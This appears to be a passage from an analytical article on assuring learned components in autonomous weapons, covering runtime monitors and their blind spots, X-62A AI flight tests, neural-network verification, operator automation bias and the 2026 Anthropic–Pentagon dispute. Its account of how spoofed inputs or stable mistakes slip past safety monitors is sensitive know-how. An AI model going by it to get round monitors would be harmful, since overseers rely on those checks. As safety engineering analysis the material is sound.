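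When the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system predicts a crash, it takes full control, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Other monitors work as filters, which interrupt the mission less because they replace the learned controller's command with the closest safe one.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two views of what engineers have to verify. Under the first, they verify the monitor, the switching logic and the backup controller, so that they can use a learned controller nobody can certify. Under the second, they do not assume that the backup is safe. A weapon needs the second, stricter approach, because an unchecked backup could be as dangerous as the network it replaces.

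### Where monitors fail

Bloomfield and colleagues divide a monitor into three kinds of guard. Applied to the depot, they might look like this:

| Guard | What it checks | Depot example | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Environment | Whether conditions match those the model was tested in | A visibility meter blocks the gun in fog | A new decoy on a clear day |
| Health | Whether the model is under stress | The score collapses when the image changes slightly | A stable, confident mistake |
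| Behaviour | Whether outputs stay within known bounds | The gun holds fire on objects too fast to be drones | A gull flying at a drone's speed |

For the health guard, Bloomfield and colleagues describe software that makes slightly altered copies of an input, changing mainly the features that most influenced the answer, and counts how many copies keep the same label. If a classifier takes 30 milliseconds per image, processing 50 copies in turn would take 1.5 seconds, which is too slow for most engagements. They also keep machine learning out of the guards in their example, because it might make the guards impossible to verify.

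A monitor needs accurate inputs. If an enemy transmits false satellite signals and a munition uses them both to navigate and to check that it is inside its permitted area, the monitor will approve an attack outside that area. Extra sensors help only if they fail independently. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors each have precision and recall of 0.9, a majority vote reaches 0.991. But if one disguise in 20 fools all five, the vote is right at most 95% of the time.

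The trigger is hard to set as well. A monitor that raises a false alarm on one frame in 100 would interrupt a 30-frame-a-second tracker about every three seconds. Operators would soon want to switch it off, but a more tolerant monitor may act too late.

For weapons, the most serious weakness is that no simple rule can identify a civilian. An instrument can check an altitude limit, but whether someone is a civilian depends on who they are and what they are doing. "Hold fire on anyone without a gun" would protect many people, but not a farmer carrying a shotgun or a soldier surrendering with a rifle still slung over one shoulder. A rule that handled such cases would have to interpret images of people, so it would need another learned component with the same problems as the first.

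A monitor can still limit the damage without recognising anybody. It can confine attacks to an area and a period, block fire near a hospital, and cap the number of shots. With a cap of two engagements an hour, the depot's gun cannot hit more than two wrong objects in that time, whatever scores the classifier gives. In a large raid, the cap would also stop the gun once it had used its two engagements for the hour, so the authority has to weigh the wrong hits the cap prevents against the drones it would let through.

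Some weapons also lack a safe fallback. A munition in the last second of its dive may be unable to miss everything that matters.

### What the X-62A tests showed

The US Air Force has tested learned controllers under such limits on the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 at its Test Pilot School. The Air Current reports that the aircraft's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits and that engineers first proved the system in the late 1990s, long before anyone installed machine learning on the aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues explain that these trips switch off the experimental software and return the aircraft to normal F-16 handling. The limits are tighter than the F-16's own, so the onboard safety pilot has room to recover.

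After the first flights with AI agents in command, DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's research agency, reported no major issues but some differences from the simulations. The opponents and weapons on those flights were simulated, but in September 2023 the agents flew dogfights against a real F-16 with a human pilot. According to the official account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, fast enough to cover that distance in just over a second. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, and the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights.

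The contractor Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes strict "knock-it-off" rules for when the teams had to break off, such as a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports that the AI never violated human norms for safe flight, but that officials withheld its win-loss record on national security grounds. The school's commandant also said that an aircraft controlled by machine learning had no route to flight certification.

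These results show that engineers can test a learned controller in a fast jet without an accident, but they are weak evidence of a low failure rate. The software kept changing, so the flights did not test a single controller. Even if all 21 flights had used the same software and none had needed intervention, they would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 13% of flights need it.

Singletary and colleagues tested a more sophisticated monitor on the same aircraft in September 2024. It blended the pilot's commands with a backup turn as the aircraft approached a limit. A human pilot, not an AI, flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break the limits on altitude, position and g-force. The monitor completed all 14 test points. Measured g-force still exceeded its limits by fractions of a g, because the monitor's mathematical guarantee applied to a simplified model of how the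 aircraft responds to commands. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied a related filter to a neural controller, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

Testing has since moved closer to combat. In February, The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reported trials of missile-evasion software. Lockheed Martin said its engineers tested updates within hours. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, with a person supervising. D'Urso's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports that AI agents on the X-62A then carried out 27 intercepts of airborne targets over eight flights using an infrared sensor.

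The X-62A's safety trips can stop an AI agent from overstressing the aircraft, but they do not check whether the agent is intercepting the right target. A programme that cites the X-62A in support of an autonomous weapon needs separate evidence that the weapon selects its targets correctly.

### Proving a network correct

Formal verification promises more than testing or monitoring because it can cover every input in a range. Its classic example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) explains why the system involves neural networks. The designers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance, but the resulting table took hundreds of gigabytes. Even a version about 180 times smaller exceeded 2 gigabytes, while a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes of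 memory. Small networks can approximate the table in far less space.

In 2017 researchers used a tool called Reluplex to prove ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. One was roughly that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching. The proof works because each hidden neuron either passes its input on unchanged (on) or outputs zero (off). Once the tool fixes which neurons are on and off, the network becomes a linear formula, and a solver can check whether any input in the range violates the property. With 300 neurons there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, on-off patterns. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by splitting a neuron into its two cases only when necessary.

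The computation needed to verify a network still grows exponentially with the network's size, and image networks can have millions of neurons. Many images also have over a million input values, compared with five for each early ACAS Xu network. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) found that most verification techniques could not handle the models in state-of-the-art systems. Christensen and colleagues cite a later comparison on collision avoidance in which no tool was both complete and scalable.

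The other problem, which faster computers would not solve, is that nobody can write down what the tool should prove for an image network. "Close ahead and approaching" is a range of distances and angles, but "every image that shows a bus" has no such definition in terms of pixels. Verifiers of image networks therefore usually prove only that small changes to one photograph do not change its label, and this proof does not extend to the next photograph.

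Christensen and colleagues avoid the need for a general proof by using what they call safety nets. They run each network on every point of a grid of possible situations, compare its advice with the original table, and store every point where the network is wrong in a table of exceptions. In flight, the system looks in the exceptions first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. They built safety nets for two simplified, open-source systems:

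| | Horizontal advice | Vertical advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share of points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the exceptions | 1.5 MiB | 221 MiB |

Both fit in current flight computers and return the same advice as the original table at every grid point. A less accurate network only makes the table of exceptions larger. On a workstation, each answer took less than a tenth of a millisecond.

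The guarantee covers only the grid points, because the system rounds each real situation to the nearest one. The simplified horizontal system also assumes both aircraft fly at one fixed speed. A comparable grid for the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points per network, and Christensen and colleagues expect a much larger safety net.

A target classifier cannot have a safety net of this kind. Even at 32 by 32 pixels, there are about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible 8-bit greyscale images, and no table of correct answers exists for checking the classifier's outputs. The method suits components with a few measured inputs and a known correct output, such as one that decides whether a munition still has time to turn away.

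### Does an operator make up for a poor score?

If nobody can prove or monitor the classifier well enough, the programme can make its output advisory. This lowers the function's criticality under MIL-STD-882E and so removes the code check that Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, call impractical for machine learning. But the classifier is no more accurate than before, so any added safety has to come from the operator.

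Suppose an overconfident classifier recommends 1,000 tracks with a score of 0.99, and 50 of them are not hostile drones. To bring the error rate down to about 1%, the operator has to reject 40 of those 50 while approving nearly all of the other 950. The operator may be able to do this with a second camera and a minute to look, but is much less likely to succeed with five seconds and the same blurred image the classifier saw.

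Experiments show that displaying a confidence score changes what people do. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 30 instructor pilots in a flight simulator a neural-network aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw its confidence change from moment to moment. The second group had fewer ice-related stalls and was more likely to reverse a response that was not working.

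A good confidence score does not always improve the final decision. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), people predicted strangers' incomes with a model's help. Those who saw confidence scores relied on the model more when its confidence was high, but the joint decisions were no more accurate. The researchers point out that people can correct a model only if they have information the model lacks. The pilots could feel how the aircraft was responding, but an analyst looking at the same image as the classifier may have no extra information.

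A warning label on an overconfident classifier is a poor substitute for correcting its scores. The most direct test of this is *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which found that miscalibrated scores made people rely on an AI at the wrong times and make worse decisions. Participants found the miscalibration hard to detect. Telling them about it helped them notice, but they then trusted the AI too little, and their decisions did not improve.

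Knowledge of AI affects automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national security context. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more experience were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short course could therefore make operators less careful than no course, although the participants were members of the public, not soldiers.

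Evidence from military users is thinner and mixed. In March 2003 a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, after the system classified the aircraft as a missile and its operators accepted the classification. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions a fighter pilot in a DARPA test who was convinced that an AI assistant was dangerous and turned it off before it could help. Neither case is a controlled experiment on displayed confidence. A programme that relies on its operators should run such an experiment with its own soldiers, using planted errors and a realistic workload, and count the errors they catch.

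Handing control back in an emergency is riskier still. Berzins (2021), in *Weapon Systems Safety When Deploying AI Technology*, found that a major cause of accidents with autopilots in aircraft and cars was a human who did not understand the situation when the system suddenly gave up control. Operators' skills also fade when the machine does most of the work. Berzins recommends warning operators early about unusual conditions and running emergency drills while the automation handles routine work. For the depot, this means alerting the operator when visibility starts to fall, before the classifier stops working.

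### The Air Force's planning trials

In 2025 the US Air Force ran experiments in which AI advised military planners. The service said that in the first, DASH-1, AI made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made. In DASH-2, that summer, six industry teams and one Air Force team built tools for matching aircraft and weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three.

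Some of the AI plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the experiment, gave the example of an infrared-guided weapon chosen for a cloudy day. He blamed the errors on the two-week limit for building the tools, and said people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. The reports omit how many of the ten plans were unworkable, so outsiders cannot compare the error rates.

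The speed advantage depends on how long that checking takes. If an officer needs two minutes per plan, checking all ten takes 20 minutes, which is longer than the human staff took to write three. The officer might check only the most promising plans, but that requires a reliable ranking, which poorly calibrated scores would not provide.

Simple rules can catch some of these mistakes. The weather forecast and the type of guidance are known, so software can reject any plan that uses an infrared weapon under cloud before an officer sees it. A runtime monitor can do much more for a planning tool than for a classifier that must tell a soldier from a civilian. But each rule covers only a mistake that somebody has thought of, and Breaking Defense notes that subtle errors take more expertise to correct.

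### Leaving the component out

The last option is to do the job without machine learning. This is the right choice when the system cannot tell whether it is operating in its permitted conditions, no monitor can contain the errors and no operator has time to catch them. It is also the easiest choice when ordinary software works nearly as well. In *ARYA*, Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) advocate rules, physics calculations and linear models instead of neural networks for all safety-critical decisions. They run a company that sells such a system. Their approach works best where the governing equations are known, as they are for a shell's trajectory but not for telling a tank from a lorry under a net.

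Removing the classifier does not always make a weapon safer. If the depot replaced it with a rule to fire at anything small and slow that approaches from the east, the gun would be predictable, but it would shoot at every gull from that direction. The programme should compare the classifier with whatever would replace it, which may be a rule like this, a tired sentry or unguided artillery.

People disagree about whether neural networks should have any place in the decision to kill. Opponents argue that nobody can foresee where a network will go wrong, so a low average error rate is not enough. Berzins takes a similar position on practical grounds, expecting that AI will not be trustworthy enough to have full control of weapons in the foreseeable future. Supporters answer that people are unpredictable too, and that most human decisions have no measured limit on errors. The human analysts in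 the Pentagon's Maven comparison also misidentified objects. If a classifier made fewer wrongful engagements than trained soldiers in the same conditions, banning it would lead to more deaths.

The supporters' comparison between soldiers and autonomous weapons is fair only if it accounts for how errors cluster. A thousand soldiers who each make mistakes 1% of the time will usually make different mistakes on different days, but a thousand munitions with the same network may all make the same mistake when the enemy changes its camouflage. The average error rate could be the same, but the munitions' worst day would be far worse. Caps on the number of attacks and staggered use can reduce this risk, so the risk supports tighter limits more than a total ban. Tighter limits would not satisfy people who object to a machine killing anyone on the basis of a probability, because they would object even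 if the machine were always right.

In 2026, a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon over the terms for using Anthropic's models became public. In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that today's frontier models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. He thought such weapons might prove critical to national defence and did not rule them out permanently. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable but, by its account, the Pentagon had not accepted.

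The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it wanted to use Anthropic's model for all lawful purposes and would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions. Parnell did not claim that current models were reliable enough. In their stated positions, the two sides disagreed less about reliability than about who should decide when a model is ready.

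Anthropic has a strong technical case, since general-purpose language models are harder to test for this job than a fixed image classifier. Their output can change with the wording of a request, and nobody can list all the situations they might face. The Pentagon can reasonably reply that a supplier should not hold a veto over lawful military decisions. But the Pentagon's own policy, Directive 3000.09, already requires realistic testing before such a weapon is fielded, and neither statement included an error rate for any model in any weapon.
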